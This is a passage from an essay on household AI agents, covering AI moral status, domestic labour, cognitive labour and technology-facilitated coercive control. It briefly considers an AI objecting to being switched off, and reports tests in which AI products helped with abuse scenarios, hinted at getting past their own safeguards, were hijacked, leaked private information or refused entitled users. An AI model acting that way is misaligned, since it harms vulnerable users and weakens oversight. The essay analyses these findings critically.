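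Taking away access works best when somebody other than the agent enforces it. If Ben cancels the data connection at his bank, the agent can't get back in through that connection, regardless of what it remembers. But cancelling doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions or delete data the provider has already copied.

Deletion depends even more on the provider, and sometimes on a court. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, though most of those users had nothing to do with the case. The general duty to keep newly deleted conversations lasted until late September.

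Ben can delete his settings and his agent's memory of his household, but he can't delete the underlying model, which millions of other people also use. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and gave the models' possible welfare as one reason. Earlier, in August 2025, it let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, though it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

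### Is it wrong to make a willing servant?

If an agent could matter morally, Ben's power over it would resemble that of a Roman master (*dominus*) over a slave. He can command it whenever he likes and erase its memories. The obvious defence is that the agent doesn't mind, since its makers trained it to be helpful. Philosophers disagree about whether training an agent not to mind makes the arrangement better or worse.

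Steve Petersen (2007), in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude*, defends making robots that want to serve. Such a robot gets what it wants when it does the laundry. Its makers haven't overridden its wishes, because it had none before they built it. Critics reply that the same reasoning would allow someone to engineer humans who are eager to serve. Petersen answers that few ethical theories can explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations don't apply to robots.

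In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI were like a person in every relevant respect, its origin could not justify treating it worse than a person. In one of their examples, an owner wants to stop paying $10 a month to maintain a robot with a human-like mind and spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. The robot objects to being killed for a magazine, and the owner replies that it should be grateful to have lived at all. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making someone creates more duties toward them, not fewer, as it does for parents.

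Their later paper, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), deals with servants who are glad to serve. They imagine a conscious space probe whose designers made it happy to fly into the sun and die there for science. They are troubled that the probe's values don't reflect its own worth, so it gives up a life like ours for far too little. They conclude that designers of such an AI should give it self-respect and enough freedom to question the purpose it was built for.

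Adam Bales (2025) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing an AI with moral status to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy. If he is right, he has given the kind of explanation Petersen found lacking for why this is wrong, and making the servant happier doesn't answer his objection.

Nobody chooses their first desires, as a defender of willing servants can point out. Evolution gave people a love of their children, and parents pass on a religion or a taste for music. Shaping someone's desires seems objectionable when the person who does it also gets the benefit and leaves the other no real chance to want anything else. Parents who raised a daughter to want nothing except to clean their house would wrong her, even if she had no earlier wishes for them to override. This fits Pettit's view that a contented slave is still a slave.

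The argument applies more directly to providers than to Ben, because providers decide what the agent wants. Ben also can't settle the matter by asking the agent whether it is content, since a model trained to be helpful would probably say yes either way.

Schwitzgebel and Garza want such an AI to be free to reject its purpose, but Ben does not want that freedom in software that can open his front door. An agent entitled to reject its purpose might also reasonably object to being switched off. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest avoiding the dilemma by not building systems whose moral status is unclear. Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, similarly argues that people should build only robots to which they owe nothing. This is an attractive answer for a household agent, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether people owe a system anything.

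### Habits of command

Giving orders to an agent might change how people treat each other, even if no agent ever matters morally. Kant similarly argued that someone who is cruel to animals becomes harder toward people.

The limited evidence on whether commanding assistants changes how people treat each other is mostly reassuring. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) had an animated character teach 22 children, aged 5 to 10, to say "bungo" when they wanted it to talk faster. Most of the children later used the word with their parents, often as a joke, but they rarely used it when a researcher talked slowly, and often just waited. They seemed to know that a command for a machine didn't suit a stranger. The study was small and short, though, and because "bungo" isn't rude, it didn't test whether rudeness carries over.

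Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *"Thank You, Siri"*, surveyed adults and found no sign that the way respondents treated digital assistants affected how they treated people. A survey like this could easily miss a slow change, and household agents are too new for anyone to have followed their users for years.

A household agent could affect other people more directly, because it deals with them on Ben's behalf. If it argues with a phone company's call-centre worker for an hour over $20, Ben never hears how tired the worker sounds. Some participants in Anthropic's market did think about the people their agents dealt with. One asked his agent to be nice because it would be trading with his colleagues, and he didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. Ben is unlikely to meet the call-centre worker, so he has less reason to worry about what the worker thinks of him.

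## What research on domestic labour shows

Rich households have long paid people to do what Ben now asks of his agent, while most other households have left it to a wife or mother. Sociologists have studied both arrangements closely. Paid and unpaid work create different kinds of dependence. An employer can dismiss a cleaner and a cleaner can resign, but Ana was never hired to remember when her mother's tablets run out, so she has no job to resign or be dismissed from.

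### Cleaners, nannies and their employers

For *Between Women*, Rollins (1985) interviewed 20 employers and 20 Black domestic workers, and took jobs as a domestic worker with ten employers around Boston. The employers controlled the pay and could end the job at any time, but they also wanted a pleasant relationship. One employer said she looked for reliability, honesty and niceness, and that "the quality of the work is probably the least important thing".

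Domestic workers learned to act friendly towards their employers. Rollins found that part of her job was to act like the person her employer wanted. Workers listened to their employers' troubles, kept quiet about their own and said thank you for gifts they had no use for. According to *Relations on the Home Front*, a book chapter on Black domestic workers and their white employers, some workers then quit without warning, which stunned employers who had thought of them as friends. The employers' power over the workers' jobs had kept them from finding out that the workers were unhappy.

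Employers also had power over workers through housing. A live-in worker who lost her job also lost her home, and while she worked there her employer could call on her at any hour. *Domestic Servants and the Color Line* describes how Black servants in the United States gained some control over their lives by living elsewhere, out of the employer's reach for at least part of the day. Employers could also withhold references. An English court ruled in 1800 that a master had no duty to give a servant one, and a servant with no reference from her last job would struggle to find another.

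Domestic workers had some power because they knew the home. A nanny knows what the baby will eat and which parent forgets to pick him up, and her replacement would need weeks to learn these things. Hondagneu-Sotelo (2006), in *Narrating the New World Domestic Order*, quotes the sociologist Bonnie Thornton Dill, who thought that being close to an employer and having loosely defined duties could together give a worker more leverage.

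Workers could also leave if they had another job to go to. In 1940 about 60% of employed Black women in the United States were domestic servants, largely because other employers turned them away. The share fell to about a third by 1960 and to 18% by 1970. The Civil Rights Act opened up other jobs in 1964, after much of this drop, so it doesn't explain the whole decline. The pattern fits Emerson's account, in which dependence falls as alternatives improve.

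Hondagneu-Sotelo's *Doméstica* (2001) studies domestic workers in Los Angeles in the 1990s, most of them immigrants from Mexico and Central America. Earlier researchers had mostly seen closeness between employer and worker as a way for employers to get extra hours and gratitude. Hondagneu-Sotelo distinguishes maternalism, in which the employer gives gifts and advice and expects thanks, from personalism, in which each treats the other as a person with a life of her own. The workers, especially nannies, wanted personalism, but their employers often wanted to be left alone.

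One employer, Karla Steinheimer, needed to hear about her baby's day but dreaded the nanny's stories about her relatives, and eventually moved her desk into her bedroom to avoid them. Another, Jenna Proust, had complete confidence in a worker called Martha but found her loud and too familiar. She had come to prefer quieter women, even one she thought incompetent at dealing with repairmen. A household agent would suit both employers because it can report on the day without expecting personal conversation in return.

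In 2011 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 189 to correct some of this imbalance. Countries that ratify it must extend any minimum wage to domestic workers and ensure that these workers are paid at least once a month and get at least 24 consecutive hours off each week. A live-in worker can leave the house on her day off and keep her own passport. These rules limit the employer's control over wages and housing, but the convention has no rules on references. Around 40 countries have ratified it, but the United States and the United Kingdom have not.

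Some employers tried to be served without being overheard. Thomas Jefferson put small shelved stands, called dumbwaiters, beside his dinner guests so that they could serve themselves and talk without enslaved servants listening. Krajewski's *The Server* traces how such work gradually passed from human servants to devices, and argues that the computers now called servers owe more than their name to those human servants. A household agent can take away the privacy Jefferson gained, even with no servant in the room, because it may keep a record of the conversation.

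### The four stages of cognitive labour

People who hire a cleaner still have some of the work to do, such as noticing that the oven is dirty and remembering to tell the cleaner. The sociologist Mary Romero, quoted in Boston University's *Analects of the Core* (2011), observed that women who employed domestic workers still accepted responsibility for the housework, even if they only supervised it.

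Sociologists call this cognitive labour, the household work of anticipating needs, finding options, deciding and checking results. Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, interviewed both members of 35 couples, all of them college-educated parents of young children. Each person first kept a log for 24 hours of every decision that had nothing to do with their job, and Daminger then asked about the entries. She describes the results for general readers in Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, where a mother called Chelsea goes through all four stages:

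1. **Anticipating.** Chelsea noticed that her toddler was waking earlier each morning and foresaw that she would lose sleep.
2. **Identifying options.** She asked other parents on Facebook, heard about clocks that turn green when a child may get up, and compared prices and features.
3. **Deciding.** She chose one of the dearer models, which she could program from her phone.
4. **Monitoring.** She watched whether her son stayed in bed longer and considered whether to look for something else.

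In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more cognitive labour overall. Women did most of the anticipating and monitoring. Couples more often shared the search for options, and they usually made decisions together. Both parents could explain their choice of daycare centre, for example, but in nearly every case the mother had started the search and drawn up the shortlist before inviting her husband to visit the finalists.

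Daminger suggests that these men got some of the power of deciding, and credit for taking part, without doing the preparation. Anticipating is also harder to fit around a job than deciding, because a couple can postpone a decision until Saturday but can't schedule when one of them will remember a dentist appointment.

Most of the people in this study were white or Asian, and all had degrees. Daminger's dissertation, *Thinking Gender* (2022), drew on interviews with 136 people from 76 different-sex couples with a wider range of incomes, and the pattern held in every class. In about a fifth of the couples, the man did more or the two shared the work roughly equally. In these couples, the woman usually earned at least as much as the man or worked at least as many hours.

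### How mothers and fathers divide the planning

Surveys show that the split also depends on the task. For *A typology of US parents' mental loads*, Weeks and Ruppanner (2024) asked 3,000 American parents to say who usually handled each of 21 tasks, from noticing that the towels need washing to choosing insurance. The tasks fell into two groups, which the researchers call daily (cleaning, schedules, childcare, social life and food) and episodic (repairs and money).

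| Average answer | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 21 tasks that "mostly me" handles | 71% | 45% |
| Share of the 15 daily tasks | 79% | 37% |
| Share of the six episodic tasks | 53% | 65% |
| Own estimate of their share of all the mental work | 78% | 61% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because mothers and fathers answered separately and most likely belonged to different families. Both also tend to say they do much of the work. For example, 61% of mothers and 57% of fathers said they were the one who kept track of household expenses. Parents may duplicate this work, or each may not notice the other doing it.

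Studies that avoid some of these problems still find an imbalance. *Beyond Time* (2025) surveyed both partners in 415 heterosexual couples with children under 11, and found that they did not share or recognise the mental load equally. In *Moms think more about household chores*, Saxbe and Aviv asked 322 mothers about their share of planning and doing each of 30 chores. The mothers reported 73% of the planning and 64% of the doing, and those with a larger share of the planning reported more depression, stress and burnout. The study can't show whether the planning or the distress came first, and it included no fathers.

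Higher earnings reduce mothers' physical work at home but apparently not their planning. *Successful career women still shoulder the majority of the mental load* (University of Bath, 2025) describes a study of 2,133 American parents with opposite-sex partners, in which mothers handled an average of 13.72 planning tasks and fathers 8.2. Mothers who earned more than $100,000 did 30% less childcare and 17% less housework than mothers who earned less, but just as much planning. The researchers, from Bath and Melbourne, call this "gendered cognitive stickiness". A cleaner or a restaurant meal can replace physical chores, but until recently few services could keep track of a family's appointments.

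An agent like Ben's could therefore relieve mothers of work that money has rarely freed them from. Ben probably connected it to the bank account because bills were already his job. Once he adds the calendar and the groceries, the agent also takes on work that most mothers say they do themselves, using settings that Ana didn't choose.

### Ana, Ben and the household's agenda

Ana's mother takes tablets every day, so somebody has to get more before they run out. The agent can change who does each stage of that job.

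| Stage | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Ana sees that the box is nearly empty | The agent counts the days since the last order |
| Identifying options | Ana rings two pharmacies | The agent checks pharmacies and delivery times |
| Deciding | Ana and Ben agree to pay for delivery | Ben approves the order on his phone |
| Monitoring | Ana checks that the right tablets came | The agent marks the parcel as delivered |

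Ana no longer does three chores, which she may be glad about, but she has also lost her part in the decision. The last row is also less complete than it looks, because a delivered parcel may contain the wrong dose and Ana will probably still open the box to check it.

If the agent does the anticipating and monitoring, whoever configures it largely sets the household's agenda. Suppose Ben tells it to watch for unusual bills, the car's service date and the medication. He leaves out his mother-in-law's eye test because Ana has always arranged it and he has never thought about it. Ana assumes the agent now handles medical matters, so the eye test doesn't happen, though nobody decided to skip it.

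Daminger herself considers anticipating less powerful than deciding, because someone who raises a problem makes the family more likely to deal with it but doesn't settle how. That seems right for the couples she interviewed. The women who anticipated needs also carried the worry, and they brought their shortlists to their husbands. But Ben gets the influence without the worry, because he chooses once what the agent should watch for. If the agent acts alone, Ana also has no later conversation in which to object.

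In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both by winning disputes and by keeping matters from coming up for decision. At home, one person can do the second without bad intentions, just by being the one who filled in an AI agent's settings.

An agent could also help Ana by making her work visible. A list of the 40 things the family had to remember this month might surprise a husband who had never noticed the planning. But the list would include only what passes through the agent, so it would leave out work such as noticing that her mother seems confused this week.

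Other people may still blame Ana when something goes wrong. Pessin and Munger (2026) showed 2,994 Americans AI-generated pictures of tidy and untidy rooms and varied the gender of the people who lived there. Gender affected the answers mainly through whom respondents held responsible for the housework. If friends and doctors judge the same way, they could blame Ana for a missed appointment that Ben's settings caused.

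### What studies of AI in families have found

No study yet seems to have measured how couples divide domestic work before and after they get a household agent. The closest evidence comes from narrower uses of AI. *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026) looked at Chinese parents who help their children with homework. Mothers carried most of the planning and much of the emotional strain, while commercial AI products mainly graded work and looked up answers, which were the tasks parents least needed to negotiate over.

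Some devices save work but also create it. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) found that smart-home technology sometimes gave parents a break, but that they had to repeat a child's words in a form the device recognised, correct its automatic routines and control what it played. The family became "a compatibility layer between the child and the product". Someone who saw only the working device would credit it with the parents' work. Families with autistic children may need more adjustments than most, but Ana does something similar if she rewrites the shopping list every Friday because the agent misreads it.

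Two in three parents in a survey cited in The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) felt that AI had reduced their mental load. The article also describes a mother in Kansas whose five-year-old couldn't borrow a library book because the family hadn't realised that returns were due on a different day each week. An agent that had read the school's printed schedule could have reminded them. But people can feel relieved even when they and their partner still divide the household work as before.

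It is also uncertain who will usually be the administrator. *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better 'Coparent' Than Men* cites a 2025 study in which women were more than 20% less likely than men to use generative AI. But Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* reports that 52.4% of active ChatGPT users had typically feminine first names by June 2025. If mothers set up the agents, they gain control over the agenda but may have to keep supervising it. Axios suggests that such tools may let male partners avoid responsibility for this work.

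### Cowan and the promise of saved time

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that "labour-saving" devices had left American housewives with as much to do as before, partly because standards rose. A family with a washing machine, for example, changes its clothes more often. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although far more homes had appliances by then.

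The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose Ben used to spend two hours comparing insurance prices once a year. The agent does the comparison and leaves him ten minutes of checking. If it then proposes a cheaper deal on some bill every month, and each takes ten minutes to check, he again spends two hours a year. He probably pays less for his bills, but he has no more free time.

Cowan also asked whose work each machine replaced. A cast-iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so men and boys spent less time chopping, while women cooked more elaborate meals on it. A household agent could save time just as unevenly. If it mainly pays bills and books repairs, it takes over the tasks fathers most often report doing, and Ana still has to notice that the children have outgrown their coats.

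Cooper (2026), in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, applies Cowan's argument to AI. She contrasts it with an estimate from the consulting firm PwC that AI support for unpaid household work could be worth $330 billion if 40% of people adopted it. Cooper expects rising standards of motherhood to take up the time saved, as they did with earlier technology. She notes that constant connection has already made many mothers feel they are never off duty.

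The comparison with appliances may be too pessimistic, mainly because washing machines never took over any planning, such as noticing that clothes were dirty. An agent that reads the school's emails, spots a clash and proposes a new time for the dentist does the first two of Daminger's four stages. Housework also didn't stay at 55 hours a week. American women's average fell from 30 hours a week in 1965 to 17.5 in 1995, although much of that drop came from women taking paid jobs and having smaller families, and men did more over the same period.

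Some large-scale evidence partly supports both sides. For *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked the browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Families who started using ChatGPT might have changed their habits anyway, for instance because a child was applying to college. To isolate the effect of adopting ChatGPT, the study used each household's 2021 browsing to estimate how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to it.

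Adoption greatly increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as education and job searches. Blank and colleagues infer that those tasks became about twice as efficient. If so, households did far more of them in the same number of hours, much as Cowan would have predicted, though she would not have predicted the increase in leisure browsing.

The estimated leisure effect calls for caution because it is so large, implying about four and a half times as much leisure browsing. Time on productive tasks didn't fall, so the extra hours must have come from activities the data don't cover, such as phone use or time away from screens. The data also describe households rather than individuals, so if Ben watches more football while Ana plans as much as before, the household still appears to have gained leisure.

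### How far an agent resembles a servant

Jesse Genet, a mother near Los Angeles, has named her team of AI agents as if they were household staff. *The Mom Who Runs a Household With a Staff of AI Agents* (Rowlands, 2026) introduces a profile that says she "hired" Claire, Sylvie, Clark, Dan and Chloe. The comparison is natural because Genet gives the orders and the agents run the errands, but it fits less well when applied to what gave employers and workers power over each other.

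| | Domestic worker | Household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Needs the wage, so the employer can threaten to stop it | Receives nothing, and the provider collects any fee |
| Housing | May lose her home along with the job | Has no home to lose |
| Leaving | Can resign for her own reasons | Cannot resign, but the provider can withdraw it |
| Past work | Needs a reference to find another post | Needs none, but the household may lose its stored history |
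| Knowledge of the home | Remembers some of it and may gossip | Can send it all to a company, which may store it |
| Reach | Works for one or a few families | May serve millions at once |

Ben can't threaten an agent with poverty or homelessness, which rules out the worst abuses of domestic service. If an agent matters morally, training it to serve willingly may still wrong it. Convention 189 wouldn't help with that, because it guarantees protections such as days off, which an agent doesn't need.

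With an AI agent, most of the bargaining power that the worker and the employer used to hold moves to the provider. The provider can raise the price, as a sought-after nanny could, and it can end the arrangement. It also holds the history that would help a replacement settle in, much as an employer once held the reference. The agent is more like a cleaner whose agency sets her duties, collects her fee, keeps her notes on the house and can recall her without asking Ben. Convention 189 assumes that the household is stronger than the person who works in it, but the household may well be weaker than such an agency.

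Providers can also use household information in ways a maid could not. A maid's gossip could embarrass a family in front of the neighbours, and employers feared it enough to buy dumbwaiters, but she could describe only the homes she had worked in. A provider can compare millions of families and use what it learns to sell them things, if its privacy policy and the law allow it.

For Ana, the agent is most like a servant in that it takes orders from her husband, Ben. But a housekeeper also knows Ana and may come to like her. If Ben asked the housekeeper to note when Ana came home each night, she could refuse or quietly tell Ana. Ben doesn't have to ask the agent, because the front-door lock may already send the time to his phone.

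## Coercive control between people who share an agent

A husband who can see what time his wife came home doesn't necessarily control her. Many couples share their locations, and Ana may be glad that Ben starts cooking when she leaves work. It is different if she has to explain every late arrival and is afraid of what he will do when he doesn't believe her.

Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolating, restricting and threatening another person that takes away their freedom. The American sociologist Evan Stark set out the idea in *Coercive Control* (2007). Researchers and police had mostly counted assaults, but Stark looked at life between them, when a man may decide whom his partner sees, what she spends and even how she cooks and cleans. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) describes this as a shift in focus from incidents to a sustained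 pattern of domination. A blocked payment or a message asking where she is can be part of such a pattern, even though each looks trivial by itself.

In England and Wales, coercive control is a crime under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015. A prosecutor has to prove four things about the accused (A) and the victim (B):

1. A repeatedly or continuously behaved towards B in a controlling or coercive way.
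2. A and B were "personally connected" at the time, for example as partners, former partners, parents of the same child or relatives.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect on B. Either B feared violence on at least two occasions, or B suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed their daily life.
4. A knew, or ought to have known, that it would have this effect.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A has a defence if A believed the behaviour was in B's best interests and the behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence does not apply if the behaviour made B fear violence.

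The offence left out former partners who lived apart until the definition changed on 5 April 2023 (Odysseos, 2023, *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*). A husband who moves out but still controls the heating from his phone can now commit the offence. The law also protects Ana's mother from Ben, because it counts a wife's parents as relatives.

Economic abuse, which can be part of coercive control, means controlling another person's ability to get, use or keep money and other resources. According to Refuge, a UK domestic abuse charity, abusers may keep a partner from her own income or pressure her into taking out loans. A survivor called Sara signed a finance agreement for a car worth over £100,000 after telling the sales staff that she didn't want it. The staff saw the couple arguing and still went ahead with the agreement.

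An agent's approval step has the same weakness as Sara's signature. If Ana approves a loan with her fingerprint, the provider knows that she agreed, but not whether she felt able to refuse.

### The evidence on abuse through technology

Refuge's specialist team for economic abuse and abuse through technology received 967 referrals between April 2025 and March 2026, up 78% from 542 in the year before. The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns* reports 829 referrals for the calendar year 2025, up 62% from 512 in 2024. The two periods share nine months, so the two sets of figures mostly describe the same increase.

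The number of survivors who reported economic abuse rose from 198 to 414, accounting for about half of the increase to March 2026. Brodie reports in *Lessons from the Frontline* that 56% of the team's referrals in 2025 were high risk. Refuge also highlights a 24% rise among survivors under 30, but total referrals rose much faster, so young people's share probably fell.

These figures come from one team, and greater awareness or more staff could explain part of the rise. They also don't measure how common such abuse is in the population.

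eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults. In that survey, 51% had experienced abuse through technology, and 37% of those said it happened in a current or former relationship, or about 19% of all adults. In a separate study of women who had experienced coercive control, 42% said their partner had abused or threatened them online, or had used technology to control or stalk them.

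The 19% can include people who received a single abusive message, so it isn't a rate of coercive control. eSafety points out that safety surveys tend to ask about single incidents and so miss the pattern. It thinks coercive control through technology is probably under-reported.

Flynn, Wheildon and colleagues (2024) interviewed survivors and the frontline workers who support them for *Technology-facilitated coercive control*, a study published by the Australian Institute of Criminology. Police often treated survivors' reports as isolated incidents rather than as part of a pattern, according to The Lawyer Mag's *How tech-facilitated coercive control can enable stalking and abuse*, and some survivors hadn't recognised what was happening to them as violence. Support services had so little money for specialist checks that they relied on phone shops or students to examine devices.

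Mina, a survivor whom Refuge supported, left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser used linked cloud accounts to locate her emergency accommodation. When she reported this, police told her there had been no crime because she had "not come to any harm".

### Why ordinary security fails at home

Engineers usually design security to keep strangers out. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic studies of smart-home security. The studies covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but almost entirely overlooked domestic abusers.

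An abuser who lives with the victim often doesn't need to hack into the victim's devices or accounts. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke to 39 survivors in New York and 50 professionals who work with survivors, such as social workers, lawyers and police officers. Of these 89 people, 20 described abusers who had bought the victim's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan. 28 said that victims had shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was still good.

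Freed and colleagues call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in like any other user and does only what the ordinary menus allow. A stronger password doesn't keep out a husband who chose it, and a security question about a first pet doesn't stop him if he knows the pet's name. If he is also the administrator, the warning about a suspicious login goes to him.

The study's numbers don't show how common each method is, because all the survivors were women, most had left their abusers, and many participants were professionals describing their clients. But the study explains well why technical skill matters so little, since even the most advanced methods it found relied on ready-made tools.

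Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem either. Levy and Schneier point out that an attacker may have authority over the victim, either by law or because of how a system works. In that case, the person who consents on the victim's behalf is also the attacker. For example, when the agent asks whether it may read the joint account, Ben answers for both himself and Ana.

Owning the device also gives an abuser leverage. A case worker in the New York study described a woman whose sick grandmother could reach her on only one number. Her partner paid for the phone and could cut it off if she didn't do as he said. Professionals often advise survivors to get their own phone, but many can't afford one. Ana would have a similar problem. She could ignore the agent, but she would still need the joint account it manages.

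Removing an abuser's access can also be dangerous. Freed and colleagues warn that he may become more violent when he finds he can no longer see what his victim is doing. A survivor may therefore need a safe place to go before changing a stolen password, although the usual security advice is to change it at once.

According to eSafety, many connected devices have no easily found list of who can use them and don't signal when a sensor is on. Researchers it cites found that the online portals for changing settings often had weak security and didn't alert users to attempted logins. Family accounts and secondary profiles can let a former partner keep control after a survivor thinks she has removed him.

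### What an agent adds

Controlling someone takes time. A husband who wants to know everything his wife does has to read her messages, look through the bank statement and remember what she told him. An agent connected to the couple's money, messages, location and devices can do most of this work for him. If Ben and Ana share such an agent, Ben could ask it one question about Ana's week and get an answer that draws on all of these sources.

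The answer may also mislead Ben. It might mention that Ana came home late three times but leave out that she was visiting her mother in hospital. If Ana never sees the answer, she can't correct it, and if Ben already suspects her, he may not look for another explanation.

An agent also enforces rules without getting tired. A husband who wants to limit his wife's spending has to notice each purchase and argue about it, and sometimes he will let one go. An agent can refuse every payment over his limit, even while he is asleep.

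*You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families use smart-home systems to manage energy, found a mild form of this in ordinary homes. One husband, Tyler, imagined that "the best way is no communication", because the devices could carry out decisions automatically. The study argues that one person's preferred temperatures or schedules start to look like the household's decision once they are in the system. Arguments about the heating give everyone a chance to change the result.

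AI could help the other members of the household too. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) suggests that AI could simplify complicated settings and act as a neutral go-between, but warns that skilled users might still override shared decisions. An agent that explained to Ana in plain language what Ben can see would reduce his advantage.

But current models aren't very good at serving several people at once. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one test, the model had to give information to people who were entitled to it and keep it from others, some of whom lied about their authority. Over ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer.

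Both kinds of failure could hurt Ana. An agent like the first might eventually tell Ben something she had said in confidence, and one like the second might refuse to tell her the balance of her own account. The tests also had a written policy on who could see what, but in Ana's home Ben writes that policy. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent that simply follows seniority could reinforce existing differences in power.

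### Documented cases and projections

There seems to be no published case yet of someone using an autonomous household agent for coercive control. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since Muse came out only in September 2026 and survivors often report abuse long after it starts. Refuge's latest yearly figures end five months before Muse's release.

The closest account, *Chapter One*, concerns chatbots. A survivor who writes as jessmaeve describes how her partner of 23 years recorded her phone calls and gave the transcripts to ChatGPT. He asked it to interpret her tone and assess whether she was manipulative. He also built a custom model to go through her journals and poems. He treated output that matched his suspicions as proof and her disagreement as an argument. He was also violent, took control of their finances and damaged her credit.

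jessmaeve doesn't think that AI caused the abuse. In her view, it supplied language and a false air of authority for what her partner already believed. Hers is one person's testimony, and the chatbot could only produce text. Still, it points to a harm that limits on an agent's access to bank accounts or door locks wouldn't prevent, because her partner supplied the material himself.

Other evidence comes from tests. eSafety cites a report that the chatbot Grok gave detailed advice when asked how to stalk a former partner, and an experiment in which researchers hijacked an AI assistant and made it operate lights and blinds. *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment that tested commercial AI products on four invented scenarios of coercive control. Some products eventually complied in longer conversations,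 and some hinted at how to get past their own safeguards.

These tests show that AI products can help an abuser, but not how often they do. The claim that household agents will make coercive control worse is therefore a projection, though a fairly strong one, because it requires only that abusers use agents as they already use phones, family accounts and smart locks.

### Three arrangements in Ana and Ben's home

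Suppose Ana and Ben agree to spend at most $600 a month on clothes and eating out. The agent warns both of them at $500 and asks before it goes over the limit, and either can change the limit. It would be strange to call this control, because the budget restricts Ben as much as Ana and she can end it whenever she likes. It could become control later, for instance if Ana wanted to raise the limit and Ben got so angry that she never mentioned it again.

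In the second arrangement, only Ben can change the budget. How much this harms Ana depends partly on whether she has other money. The agent's refusals are an annoyance if her wages go into her own account. But if all her money is in the account the agent manages, she depends on Ben in Emerson's sense and may have to ask him for her bus fare.

A limit that only one partner can change isn't always abusive, though. Ana might have a gambling problem and ask Ben to lock her out of betting sites, just as Pettit's Andrea gave away the key to her drinks cupboard. The case is harder to judge if Ben imposed the lock after she had lost their savings. He could argue that he was acting in her best interests, but under section 76 his behaviour would also have to be reasonable. A block on betting sites might well be reasonable, but a block on every purchase over $10 that was still in place three years later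 probably wouldn't be.

The agent also raises a legal question about repetition. Ben might set the limit once, and the agent might then refuse Ana's payments every week for a year. A better reading is that he behaves continuously for as long as he knows about the refusals and leaves the limit in place, though he could argue that he acted only once. Courts don't seem to have decided such a case.

The third arrangement has no limits. The agent sends Ben an alert whenever anyone spends money from the joint account, and Ana gets no alerts. This could easily happen by accident, because Ben installed the agent and the alerts go to his phone. He may never read them. But if he asks Ana about a $14 lunch every time she meets her sister, she may stop going, which would isolate her even though he never refused a payment.

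Levy and Schneier describe how mixed the motives can be. A man may want to see when his wife is on her way home so that he can start dinner, and also to check that she isn't near a particular person's house. The alert is the same in both cases. Ben may not know which reason matters more to him.

These arrangements can be harmless or abusive, depending on whether Ana knows about them, whether she can change them, and whether she has money she can spend without asking. What she expects to happen if she refuses matters most. Equal access to the settings helps her little if she is too frightened to use it. The agent can see who changed a setting and when, but it can't see that Ana left a setting unchanged out of fear.

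### Whether an agent should detect abuse

An agent might detect a pattern that police and friends miss. It could have a dated record of every blocked payment and every demand to know where Ana was. A survivor needs such a record when police treat each report as a separate incident. At least nine survivors in the New York study said their abuser had found and deleted the evidence they had collected. A record that Ben couldn't delete would help Ana, provided she could reach it safely.

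Building an agent that recognises abuse by itself is much harder. Chang and colleagues tested whether seven AI models recognised coercive control when a woman described it. In their scenario, her boyfriend wants to see her location and says that refusing means she doesn't care about him. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises, accepts all the blame and promises to do what he says. The researchers varied his reasons and his distress, wrote the request in nine languages and collected 3,528 responses.

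GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five models declined in 70% of English trials, 36% of Hindi trials and 20% of Chinese trials. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese, so a model that does well in an English safety test may offer little protection in another language.

The boyfriend's excuse could also change the result, which matters because real abusers give excuses too, and some are true. In Hindi, the five models called the tracking a form of control 83% of the time when he said he wanted to protect her, but only 40% when he said a former girlfriend had cheated on him.

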